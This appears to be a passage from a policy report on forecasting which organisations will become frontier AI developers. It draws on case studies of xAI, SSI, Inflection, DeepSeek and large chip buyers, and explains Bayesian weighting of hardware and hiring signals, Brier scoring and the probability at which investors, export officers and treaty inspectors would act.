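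The next major version, Grok-2, was almost certainly a frontier model. xAI's *Grok-2 Beta Release* (13 August 2024) reports that it scored 87.5% on MMLU, compared with 88.7% for GPT-4o and 88.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The lead time from the hires was about eight months to Grok-1 and 17 months to Grok-2. Each lead time is about a month shorter if counted from the report about the chips.

The most obvious signal came much later, in July 2024, when Musk announced that xAI had started training on 100,000 H100s in Memphis. Grok-2 came out three weeks after the announcement, so anyone who waited for a cluster that large before flagging xAI would have had almost no warning.

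### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced it publicly, so people could learn that it existed without looking for its chips. Fortune (2024) reported that it would have offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv to recruit the best people.

Evidence of SSI's hardware came from its suppliers. In April 2025 Google announced that SSI would use its TPUs, according to Data Center Dynamics. Days later, Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* (2025) described both Alphabet and Nvidia as investors. On 27 July 2026 SSI announced a deal with Nvidia for its new Vera Rubin chips, which SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) says will increase SSI's computing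 power by an order of magnitude. Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) gives the period as 12 months. An analyst can't convert a tenfold increase into H100e without knowing the starting amount.

The forecasting company FutureSearch reports in *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* that Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has about $8 billion in funding and roughly 50 employees. That is $160 million per employee, far more than SSI could sensibly spend on salaries, so most of the money is presumably for computing. Yet by 25 November 2026 SSI had released no model, product or paper. An investor had said in July that a model would arrive in August, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* raised the same possibility. In August FutureSearch gave SSI a 38% chance of releasing or announcing something before the end of the year, but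 it has since lowered this to 3%.

FutureSearch's median forecasts of when SSI will have a frontier model also vary, from early 2029 in an older forecast to June 2030 and April 2031 in two others. All three set a high bar. In the April 2031 forecast, a laboratory must reach the top five on a recognised index or, if it releases nothing, independent experts must credibly place it in that class. SSI could come within a year of the best models much sooner.

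SSI may already have such a model. An analyst therefore can't count it as a success or a false alarm, and can only record a lead time of at least 29 months, which statisticians call a censored observation. Leaving SSI out would make lead times look shorter than they are, because the slowest organisations are the most likely to be unfinished. Counting it as a false alarm could make the signals look worse than they are.

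### Inflection AI and Microsoft

Inflection AI launched in March 2022 with an experienced team, including the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. In June 2023 it released its first model, Inflection-1, and announced $1.3 billion in funding and plans for a cluster of 22,000 H100s. Measured by hardware, it was one of the strongest candidates of the time. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff, including Suleyman and another co-founder, and Inflection turned to products for businesses.

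Inflection-1 was not far from the frontier, so this was not a false alarm. In the table of scores that xAI published with Grok-1, the two companies' first models scored close to each other on some tests.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | Inflection-1 | Grok-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 70.0% | 72.7% | 73.0% |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 57.1% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 23.5% | 16.0% | 23.9% |
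| HumanEval (programming) | 48.1% | 35.4% | 63.2% |

Inflection-1 was weaker than Grok-1 at programming and harder mathematics, but it came out more than four months earlier. An analyst in late 2023 would have had good reason to watch both companies. From the hardware signals, the analyst could have correctly identified Inflection as a serious effort, arguably with a near-frontier model, but would have had little basis for predicting that it would soon lose its staff and no way to tell whether it would remain independent.

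After March 2024, an analyst would have done better to follow Inflection's researchers, who led to Microsoft, than to keep tracking Inflection's chips. Microsoft's own chip purchases were very weak evidence of whether it would train its own frontier models, because it had been one of Nvidia's largest customers for years and OpenAI was its main AI partner. Its hiring of a complete team that had just built a frontier model was much stronger evidence.

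On 2 June 2026 Microsoft launched seven models that it had trained from scratch. The blogger jdinkla reports that one of them, MAI-Thinking-1, scored 53% on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test. That is near the level of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The lead time is therefore about 26 months, counted from when Microsoft hired Inflection's team. It would be 17 months if an earlier model, MAI-1, which Microsoft previewed in August 2025, is considered near-frontier.

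A later signal, the April 2026 contract amendment that made Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI non-exclusive, came less than two months before the launch. The motive became clearer after the launch, when *AI model mania and the new chip gold rush* (Hof, 2026) reported that Microsoft intended to replace OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own in some products to save money. High spending on other companies' models might therefore be an early reason to watch a company, though many such companies will never train a model.

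### Large purchases without a frontier developer

Chip purchases by states can trigger several alarms at once. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that South Korea's government and four companies, Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver, would get more than 260,000 of its GPUs. If all are Blackwells, they amount to about 650,000 H100e, more than 160 times the alarm level. But the buyers planned to run factories and develop robots and self-driving cars as well as train language models. It is too early to score any of the five, because only 14 months have passed since the announcement, less time than DeepSeek took to go from its plan to V3.

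In the Gulf, the owner or host of a cluster may not be the one that trains on it. The Emirati company G42 and its partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, with OpenAI as a user from the start. Anyone who took the site as evidence of a new Emirati developer would have mistaken an established American developer for one. A search for chips in the Emirates would also have missed the training of Falcon 180B, a large model that Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute released in September 2023, because the institute rented up to 4,096 A100s from Amazon to train it. Over the next two years the institute mostly released much smaller models.

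Companies that serve other developers' models are likely to cause a growing number of false alarms. Many of these start-ups used to lease computing power from cloud companies and resell it without owning any chips. According to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*, some have begun to buy chips because they can't find enough capacity to serve their customers. Much like an emerging developer, such a start-up has machine-learning engineers, investors and a sudden order for accelerators. The main differences are that it already has customers for the capacity and doesn't need pretraining researchers.

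A company can also move between the two groups. xAI, after its merger with SpaceX, now rents much of its hardware to other developers.

Some buyers barely use their chips. Wallstreetcn's *The Hidden World of China's Computing Power* (2025) describes idle computing capacity and unopened graphics cards in China after demand proved lukewarm in 2024. Speculators who bought chips during a shortage would have looked like AI companies in any sales record.

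Other organisations train a model that falls short of the frontier. Thinking Machines, founded by former OpenAI staff, released its first model in 2026. According to FutureSearch, it scored about 20 points below the best models on the Artificial Analysis index, a large gap given that those models scored in the mid-to-high 50s. An analyst who had flagged Thinking Machines would have been right that it was trying to build a frontier model, but probably wrong to expect it to succeed.

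### The record so far

The lead times in the table start from the first signal that was both public and reasonably specific, which excludes the chips High-Flyer bought in 2021.

| Organisation | Chips or cloud capacity became public | Key people or plans became public | First near-frontier model | Lead time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | By May 2023 | April 2023 | V3, December 2024 | 20 months | Hit, which few in the West noticed |
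| xAI | April 2023 | By early March 2023 | Grok-1, November 2023 (narrowly) | 8 months | Hit |
| Microsoft | Years before | March 2024 | MAI-Thinking-1, June 2026 | 26 months | Hit from hiring, not from chips |
| Inflection AI | June 2023 | March 2022 | Inflection-1, June 2023 (arguably) | 15 months | Real effort that lost its staff |
| SSI | April 2025 | June 2024 | None public | At least 29 months | Unresolved |
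| Technology Innovation Institute | With the model | Not established | Falcon 180B, September 2023 (doubtful) | None from chips | Missed by a search for owned chips |
| South Korean buyers | October 2025 | October 2025 | Not yet scored | – | Too early |
| Inference start-ups | When they buy chips | No pretraining team | None expected | – | False alarm |

People or plans came before chips at all five laboratories in the top rows, not counting the chips that Microsoft and High-Flyer already had for other purposes. Inflection announced its cluster 15 months after its launch, while xAI's chips followed its hires by only about one month. This order makes sense because somebody has to decide to train a model before ordering hardware for it. But these laboratories were mostly happy to attract attention, and a concealed project's chips might be visible before its people or plans.

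The most specific signal was usually a company's own statement that it would build general-purpose models, followed by the hiring of people who had already done so. Both signals would miss a developer that kept its plans private and trained new graduates. DeepSeek trained new graduates, but Liang announced his plans. If he had not, an analyst would have seen only a hedge fund with many GPUs and some junior vacancies.

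Every near-frontier developer in the table gave some sign beforehand, and Xiaomi too had appeared in unconfirmed reports about a year before its strong model. DeepSeek came closest to going unnoticed, at least in the West, because few people there were reading Chinese interviews with hedge-fund managers. Anyone who counted only the chips in Falcon 180B's home country would have missed it.

### Who is missing from the record

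Developers that succeeded are easy to list because their models are public and journalists have reconstructed how they started. Journalists rarely do the same for failed projects. A bank that bought 5,000 accelerators, considered training a large model and used them for fraud detection instead may never have told anyone.

Testing a signal only on well-known developers can make it look much better than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 organisations acquire at least 4,000 H100e in a year and that five of them later release a near-frontier model. If a history of the subject covers only those five and three well-known failures, the success rate among buyers appears to be five in eight. The actual rate is five in 100, because the history omits the other 92 organisations.

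Undiscovered projects make the share of developers that gave some public warning look higher than it is. A government that trained a strong model in secret would count as a miss, but nobody can add it to the list until it comes to light. All the successes in the table are organisations that eventually wanted people to use their models, so they are a poor guide to organisations that don't.

Hindsight also affects which traces people find. Reporters looked for High-Flyer's old chip orders because DeepSeek had become famous, and few have looked for other hedge funds' orders. If ten other funds bought A100s in 2021 and none trained a large model, such a purchase was a much weaker signal than it seems from DeepSeek's case alone.

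Even without these problems, the sample is too small to show much. Counting Xiaomi and Inflection, five developers each gave some public warning at least six months before a near-frontier model. Signals that miss 45% of new developers would still appear in all five cases about once in 20 tries, so the record is compatible with a miss rate that high.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start from a list of organisations compiled without knowing how they turned out. The researcher could pick a past date, say 1 January 2023, and list every organisation that then owned or rented more than a set number of chips. The list could start from Epoch AI's database of more than 500 GPU clusters and supercomputers. That database lists facilities, so the researcher would have to work out which ones belong to the same organisation and add tenants. The list would also need to include new laboratories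 that had hired people but not yet obtained chips.

Next, the researcher would collect only documents published by that date and give them to somebody who estimates each organisation's chance of becoming a frontier developer. This person should not know which organisations became one, which is hard to arrange. Removing the names helps a little, but anyone who follows AI would recognise a Chinese hedge fund with 10,000 A100s. A language model trained on later news would have the same problem.

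The test also needs a definition of success fixed in advance, because the results depend heavily on how borderline cases such as Grok-1 and Inflection-1 are classified. One option is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a model within 14 points of the record is roughly within a year of the frontier. OpenAI's o1 held the record in December 2024 with about 143, so the threshold for that month would be about 129. Progress was slower before reasoning models appeared, so a better threshold for older models would be the actual record from a year earlier.

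The test should run for at least three years, because Microsoft took 26 months and SSI has already taken longer. Organisations with no model by the end should stay in the results as unresolved if they still seem to be trying. The test should also compare the hardware signals with a simple rule, such as flagging every new laboratory that raises $1 billion. If chip records reveal no developers that funding news would have missed, they are of little use for this purpose, however often they are right.

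The size of the list is the hardest requirement to meet. If 5% of the organisations on it become frontier developers, the researcher needs 400 organisations to get about 20 successes. Few new developers appear each year, so a single starting date probably won't provide 20, and the researcher would have to repeat the exercise for several dates.

Forecasts avoid the problem of hindsight. FutureSearch has published median dates for when six new laboratories will first have a frontier model, from April 2031 for SSI and October 2031 for Reflection AI to June 2039 for AMI Labs. These dates will eventually help check how well forecasters judge money, compute and talent. But all six laboratories were already public, so the forecasts can't show whether anyone could find an unknown developer. To test that, analysts would have to list the obscure chip buyers they suspect today, give a probability for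 each, and leave the list unchanged until the results come in. Even then, a secret project missing from the list would count as a miss only if it later came to light, as Iraq's calutrons did after the Gulf War.

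## Turning several signals into one forecast

To give each suspected developer a probability, an analyst has to combine the evidence from its chips, leases and hires. The standard method is Bayes' rule. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick describes a CIA trial he took part in, which tested the rule for warnings of war. The analysts judged each piece of evidence separately and a computer combined their judgments, because some psychologists had found that people are better at judging individual pieces of evidence than at combining them.

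### Bayes' rule in odds form

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a hypothesis is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*). The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. In Zlotnick's example, a foreign power moves troops to a border, which the analyst thinks is twice as likely if war is imminent as if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds of war double, whatever they were before.

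Suppose, for illustration, that 200 organisations have large clusters and ten of them begin frontier training. Eight of those ten (80%) advertise for pretraining researchers, as do 38 of the other 190 (20%), so the likelihood ratio is 4. Half of the ten sign a contract for a large block of rented chips, compared with a tenth of the others, so the ratio for that signal is 5. The lower half of the table uses the same two signals but assumes that ten of 2,000 organisations begin frontier training.

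| | Real efforts | Others | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Base rate of 5%** | 10 | 190 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| After the hiring signal | 8 | 38 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| After the contract as well | 4 | 3.8 | 20 to 19 | 51% |
| **Base rate of 0.5%** | 10 | 1,990 | 1 to 199 | 0.5% |
| After the hiring signal | 8 | 398 | 4 to 199 | 2% |
| After the contract as well | 4 | 39.8 | 20 to 199 | 9% |

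At the lower base rate, about ten in eleven organisations with both signals have no frontier effort. The analyst would need a further signal with a ratio of about 10 to get back to 50%.

Nobody has measured these ratios for AI developers, so an analyst should check how much the answer depends on them. Halving both ratios would lower the probability from 51% to 21%, and doubling both would raise it to 81%.

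### Choosing the starting odds

The base rate depends on which organisations the analyst uses for comparison. One unusual possible entrant is the American government. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop where six professional forecasters and five policy experts estimated the chance that a government-led project would build and acquire the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, if such a system first appeared in the United States by 2035.

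The organisers gave the participants data on 35 earlier American innovations. Governments led 23% of past AI developments but 78% of megaprojects. Using megaprojects instead of past AI developments as the reference group multiplies the odds of a government-led project by about 12, three times the multiplier from the hiring signal above. The participants' average forecast was 34%, with a 90% interval of 11–61%, and three hours of discussion barely changed it.

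Chip buyers present the same difficulty. High-Flyer was a hedge fund, and hardly any hedge funds train general-purpose models, but its stock of A100s in 2022 put it in a group with four major technology companies. An analyst could run the calculation twice, starting from each group in turn, and report both answers if they differ a lot.

### Signals that share a source

Multiplying two likelihood ratios is correct only if the second signal is just as informative once the first is known. Suppose a newspaper reports the rental contract from the example, and a week later an analyst's note mentions it too. Either report alone would have a ratio of 5. Multiplying the odds after the hiring signal by both ratios gives 100 to 19, or 84%, but this counts the same contract twice.

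But suppose both writers heard about the contract from the same employee of the landlord. The note's writer would then have repeated the story whether or not the organisation was training a model, so the note's ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 51%. If the note's writer had also confirmed the story with somebody else, the ratio might be 1.5, which would raise the probability to 61%. The CIA's view of Iraq's aluminium tubes gained the same kind of false support from an Army opinion that involved little checking.

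Signals can also overlap because they have a common cause. A company that adapts open-weight models on a large scale might both advertise for pretraining researchers and rent many chips. Suppose that, among organisations without a frontier effort, those that place such advertisements sign large contracts 20% of the time instead of 10%. The contract's ratio is then 2.5, and the final probability is 34%, not the 51% in the worked example, which was calculated on the assumption that the signals don't overlap in this way.

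Zlotnick describes a related problem, in which earlier evidence makes later evidence less useful. In the example, a big power has threatened a small neighbour for weeks, so by the time its troops move, the only plausible explanations are an invasion or extreme pressure just short of one. Troop movements are about equally likely in both cases, so their likelihood ratio is about 1. Similarly, once an analyst has established that a company is either a frontier developer or a large neocloud, another order for 20,000 chips hardly helps to tell which it is.

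### Doubtful, old and misleading evidence

A report of a contract is weaker evidence than the contract itself. Suppose a newsletter reports 80% of real contracts, and wrongly reports one for 5% of the organisations that have none. The ratio falls from 5 to 3.4, and the probability after the hiring signal becomes 42%. The error rate should come from the newsletter's record, not from how believable this story seems. Zlotnick notes that analysts in 1962 may have doubted Cuban refugees' reports of missiles because they already doubted that Moscow would send any.

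Evidence also goes out of date. A senior hire from two years ago is weak evidence if the recruit has since left, as Inflection's researchers did, so the analyst has to review old ratios as well as add new ones.

Some evidence affects the outcome it seems to predict. President Kennedy publicly warned against putting missiles in Cuba, hoping to make it less likely. Applying Bayes' rule mechanically would have raised the odds of missiles, since a president is more likely to give such a warning when he expects them. An export ban on a suspected AI developer is similar, because it suggests that officials know something and also makes training harder. For such cases, Zlotnick advises imagining even odds before the news, judging directly what the odds would be after it, and using that answer as the likelihood ratio.

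### When a search finds nothing

The absence of a signal also has a likelihood ratio. In the worked example, 20% of real efforts and 80% of other organisations don't advertise for pretraining researchers. Finding no advertisement therefore divides the odds by four and lowers the probability from 5% to 1.3%. This update is valid only if somebody has searched properly for advertisements.

Now suppose that two of the ten developers conceal their hiring, and that each has a 25% chance of being noticed. The organisations with no visible hiring would then include, on average, 1.6 open developers, 1.5 concealed ones and 152 others. The chance that any one of them is a developer falls to 2%. But nearly half of the remaining developers are concealed, up from a fifth, because the search misses 75% of concealed developers and only 20% of open ones.

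If concealed developers never advertised, not advertising would be slightly more common among them than among ordinary organisations. The absence of adverts would then raise the probability that a suspected organisation is a concealed developer from 5% to 6%, which is too small an increase to justify suspecting every company that doesn't advertise.

Finding no sign of a developer is more informative when sites are inspected, because a developer can't hide from inspections just by keeping quiet. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a secret training run split into groups of 16 chips, with each group drawing power at an ordinary American site. About 235,000 sites could hide such a group. If the run needs 130 of them, fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

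Each inspection has about a one in 1,800 chance of hitting a hidden group, so 5,400 inspections over two years, the time allowed for the run, would miss every group about 5% of the time. If none found anything, the odds of such a run would fall by a factor of 20, taking an initial 5% probability to about 0.3%. This calculation assumes that inspectors recognise the chips when they visit, and it excludes data centres and cryptocurrency mines, which a treaty would require their owners to declare.

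A search that finds no hidden capacity also becomes less informative as new chips reach the market. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if an agreement tracked all new chips, inspectors would need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement began.

### Wording a forecast that somebody can score

A forecast should name the organisation, a level of capability or computation, and a date, because a claim such as "this company will become a major force in AI" is impossible to score. A usable forecast would be "There is a 17% chance that by 31 December 2028 this company will have released a general-purpose model that it pretrained itself and that scores, on the model's release date, within 14 points of the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index." The forecaster should also name a substitute index in case Epoch AI stops publishing this one, and somebody to settle disputes.

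Compute levels can be harder to check than capability, though they look more objective. Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^25 FLOP in China*, a question on a play-money prediction market, could resolve "yes" only if a credible public report before 2025 gave a clear calculation and placed the run in China. The question had rules for retracted and conflicting reports, but if a developer had trained such a model and kept the total secret, it would still have resolved "no". A forecast about a concealed project should therefore state whether it concerns the project's existence or its public discovery.

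Ownership needs a definition as well. The workshop on the American government counted a project as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and acquired the final model. A company's project would not have qualified if a law only made the company hand over the finished model.

Vague terms can lead a forecasting site to annul a question after years of forecasts. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) asked Metaculus forecasters about several years. The answer was "no" for 2024 and "yes" for 2025, but Metaculus annulled the 2026 part.

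### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 17% scores 0.69 if the event happens and 0.03 if it doesn't. A forecaster's record is the average score over many forecasts.

Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Lower scores are better, and someone who believes the chance is 17% can expect a score of 0.14 by reporting 17%, compared with 0.17 for reporting 0% and 0.25 for reporting 50%.

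Scores on rare events look good even when the forecaster knows nothing. In the example with 200 organisations, a forecaster who gives all of them 0% scores 0.050. Giving each the base rate of 5% scores 0.048, using the hiring signal lowers this to 0.043, and using both signals correctly lowers it to 0.037. The useful measure is the improvement on the base-rate forecast's score, which is about a fifth when both signals are used correctly.

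Early forecasts should stay in the record. If Safe Superintelligence releases nothing before the end of 2026, FutureSearch's August forecast of 38% will score 0.14 and its later forecast of 3% will score 0.001. Counting only the later forecast would hide how little the forecasters knew when there was still plenty of lead time.

### Published forecasts of new developers

Two Metaculus questions from May 2023 have resolved "yes". *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023) had a community forecast of 85% and resolved in September 2023. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) had a forecast of 83% and resolved in May 2024. The first lab to qualify was therefore presumably outside China, and the timing fits the release of Abu Dhabi's Falcon 180B.

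| Forecast | Probability | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory in a non-democracy before 2026 | 85% | Yes | 0.02 |
| Frontier laboratory in China before 2026 | 83% | Yes | 0.03 |
| Anthropic becomes a "third pole" of research by 2022 | None given | Miss | Impossible |
| Chinese laboratory tops a major leaderboard by 2026 | None given | Hit | Impossible |

The first two scores are excellent, but two successes are too few to show that forecasters are well calibrated. Neither question required forecasters to name the organisation that would qualify, and predicting that some Chinese company will succeed is much easier than predicting that DeepSeek will.

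The last two rows come from State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), which grades 69 forecasts made since 2018 and counts 48% as hits. The 2021 Anthropic forecast got the date wrong but correctly identified the company, which is now one of the leading developers. The Chinese forecast succeeded because Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached first place on a web-development leaderboard in July 2026, which is a fairly generous test of overtaking the frontier.

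Naming organisations went less well. Manifold's *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as the frontier laboratories in late April 2023. It listed Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face among those that would join them with about ten times more training compute. It did not name xAI or DeepSeek, although in the previous three weeks the press had reported Musk's chip purchase and High-Flyer had announced its plan for large models. The list probably reflected who had already trained large models, so it missed organisations that had only begun to prepare.

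Manifold's *Will a new lab create a top-performing AI frontier model before 2028?* is still open. To count, a lab must not be on a fixed list of established companies, and its model must rank at least a clear second. Traders gave this a 60% chance in early January 2025, before DeepSeek released R1, then 75% in February and 90% by April. The odds rose from 1.5 to 9, so traders treated the news of those months as if it had a combined likelihood ratio of 6. Fewer than 50 people had traded, and they were still arguing about whether R1 qualified.

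*How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023) had a community estimate of six labs in late October 2025. On a related question about how many new laboratories would be leading ones within two years of their founding before 2030, forecasters gave 45% to two or three and 41% to none or one. A forecast of ten new successes a year would therefore be far too high, although an analyst who counts every serious attempt should use a higher base rate.

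A forecast listed with Metaculus' *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* gave a 99% chance that a Chinese firm would place a large order for Chinese AI chips before 2027. An event this likely is nearly useless as a signal when it happens, because it can raise a 5% probability to at most 5.05%.

### Setting the alarm level

The probability at which somebody should act depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes:

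alarm level = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The costs below are invented, but the differences between the users are realistic.

| User and action | False alarm | Miss | Relative cost | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor buys a stake | Loses $10 million | Forgoes a $40 million profit | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Export-control officer blocks a shipment | An honest company loses its order | A hidden effort gets the chips | 1 to 1 | 50% |
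| Treaty inspector sends a team | A wasted visit | An undetected violation | 1 to 99 | 1% |

The investor would buy at 51% and at 34%, but not at 17%. The officer would block the shipment at 51% and let it through at 34%, so the officer's decision depends on whether the analyst allowed for overlap between the hiring and contract signals. The officer can take less disruptive steps, such as asking the buyer where the chips will run, at a much lower probability.

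With ten real efforts among 2,000 organisations, the inspector would visit all 406 that show the hiring signal, since each has a 2% chance of being a real effort. These visits would reach eight of the ten. If the inspector can manage only 100 visits, they should start with the most likely organisations, which in effect raises the alarm level. An accusation needs much stronger evidence than a visit does. Zlotnick's worry about "cry-wolf" alarms applies here, because governments that have heard many false accusations may ignore a true one.

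Analysts should estimate the probability without regard to how harmful an error would be. If an analyst reports 30% instead of 9% because a miss would be terrible, and the inspector then sets a low alarm threshold for the same reason, the harm from a miss is counted twice.

Inspectors can reduce misses without lowering the alarm level by combining methods. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that every verification tool is imperfect and that inspectors will often need several. Two methods that each detect 70% of violations would together miss 9% if their failures were independent. The real miss rate would probably be higher, because a violator who knows both methods will look for a site that escapes both.

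*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* bases the inspector's target for detection on whether a government would expect to gain by cheating. A rational government cheats only if the chance of being caught times the penalty is smaller than the chance of escaping times the gain. If the chance of detection is 95%, cheating is worthwhile only if the gain is more than 19 times the penalty. At 90%, the gain must be more than nine times the penalty. A government that expects frontier AI to decide its next war may think the gain is that large.
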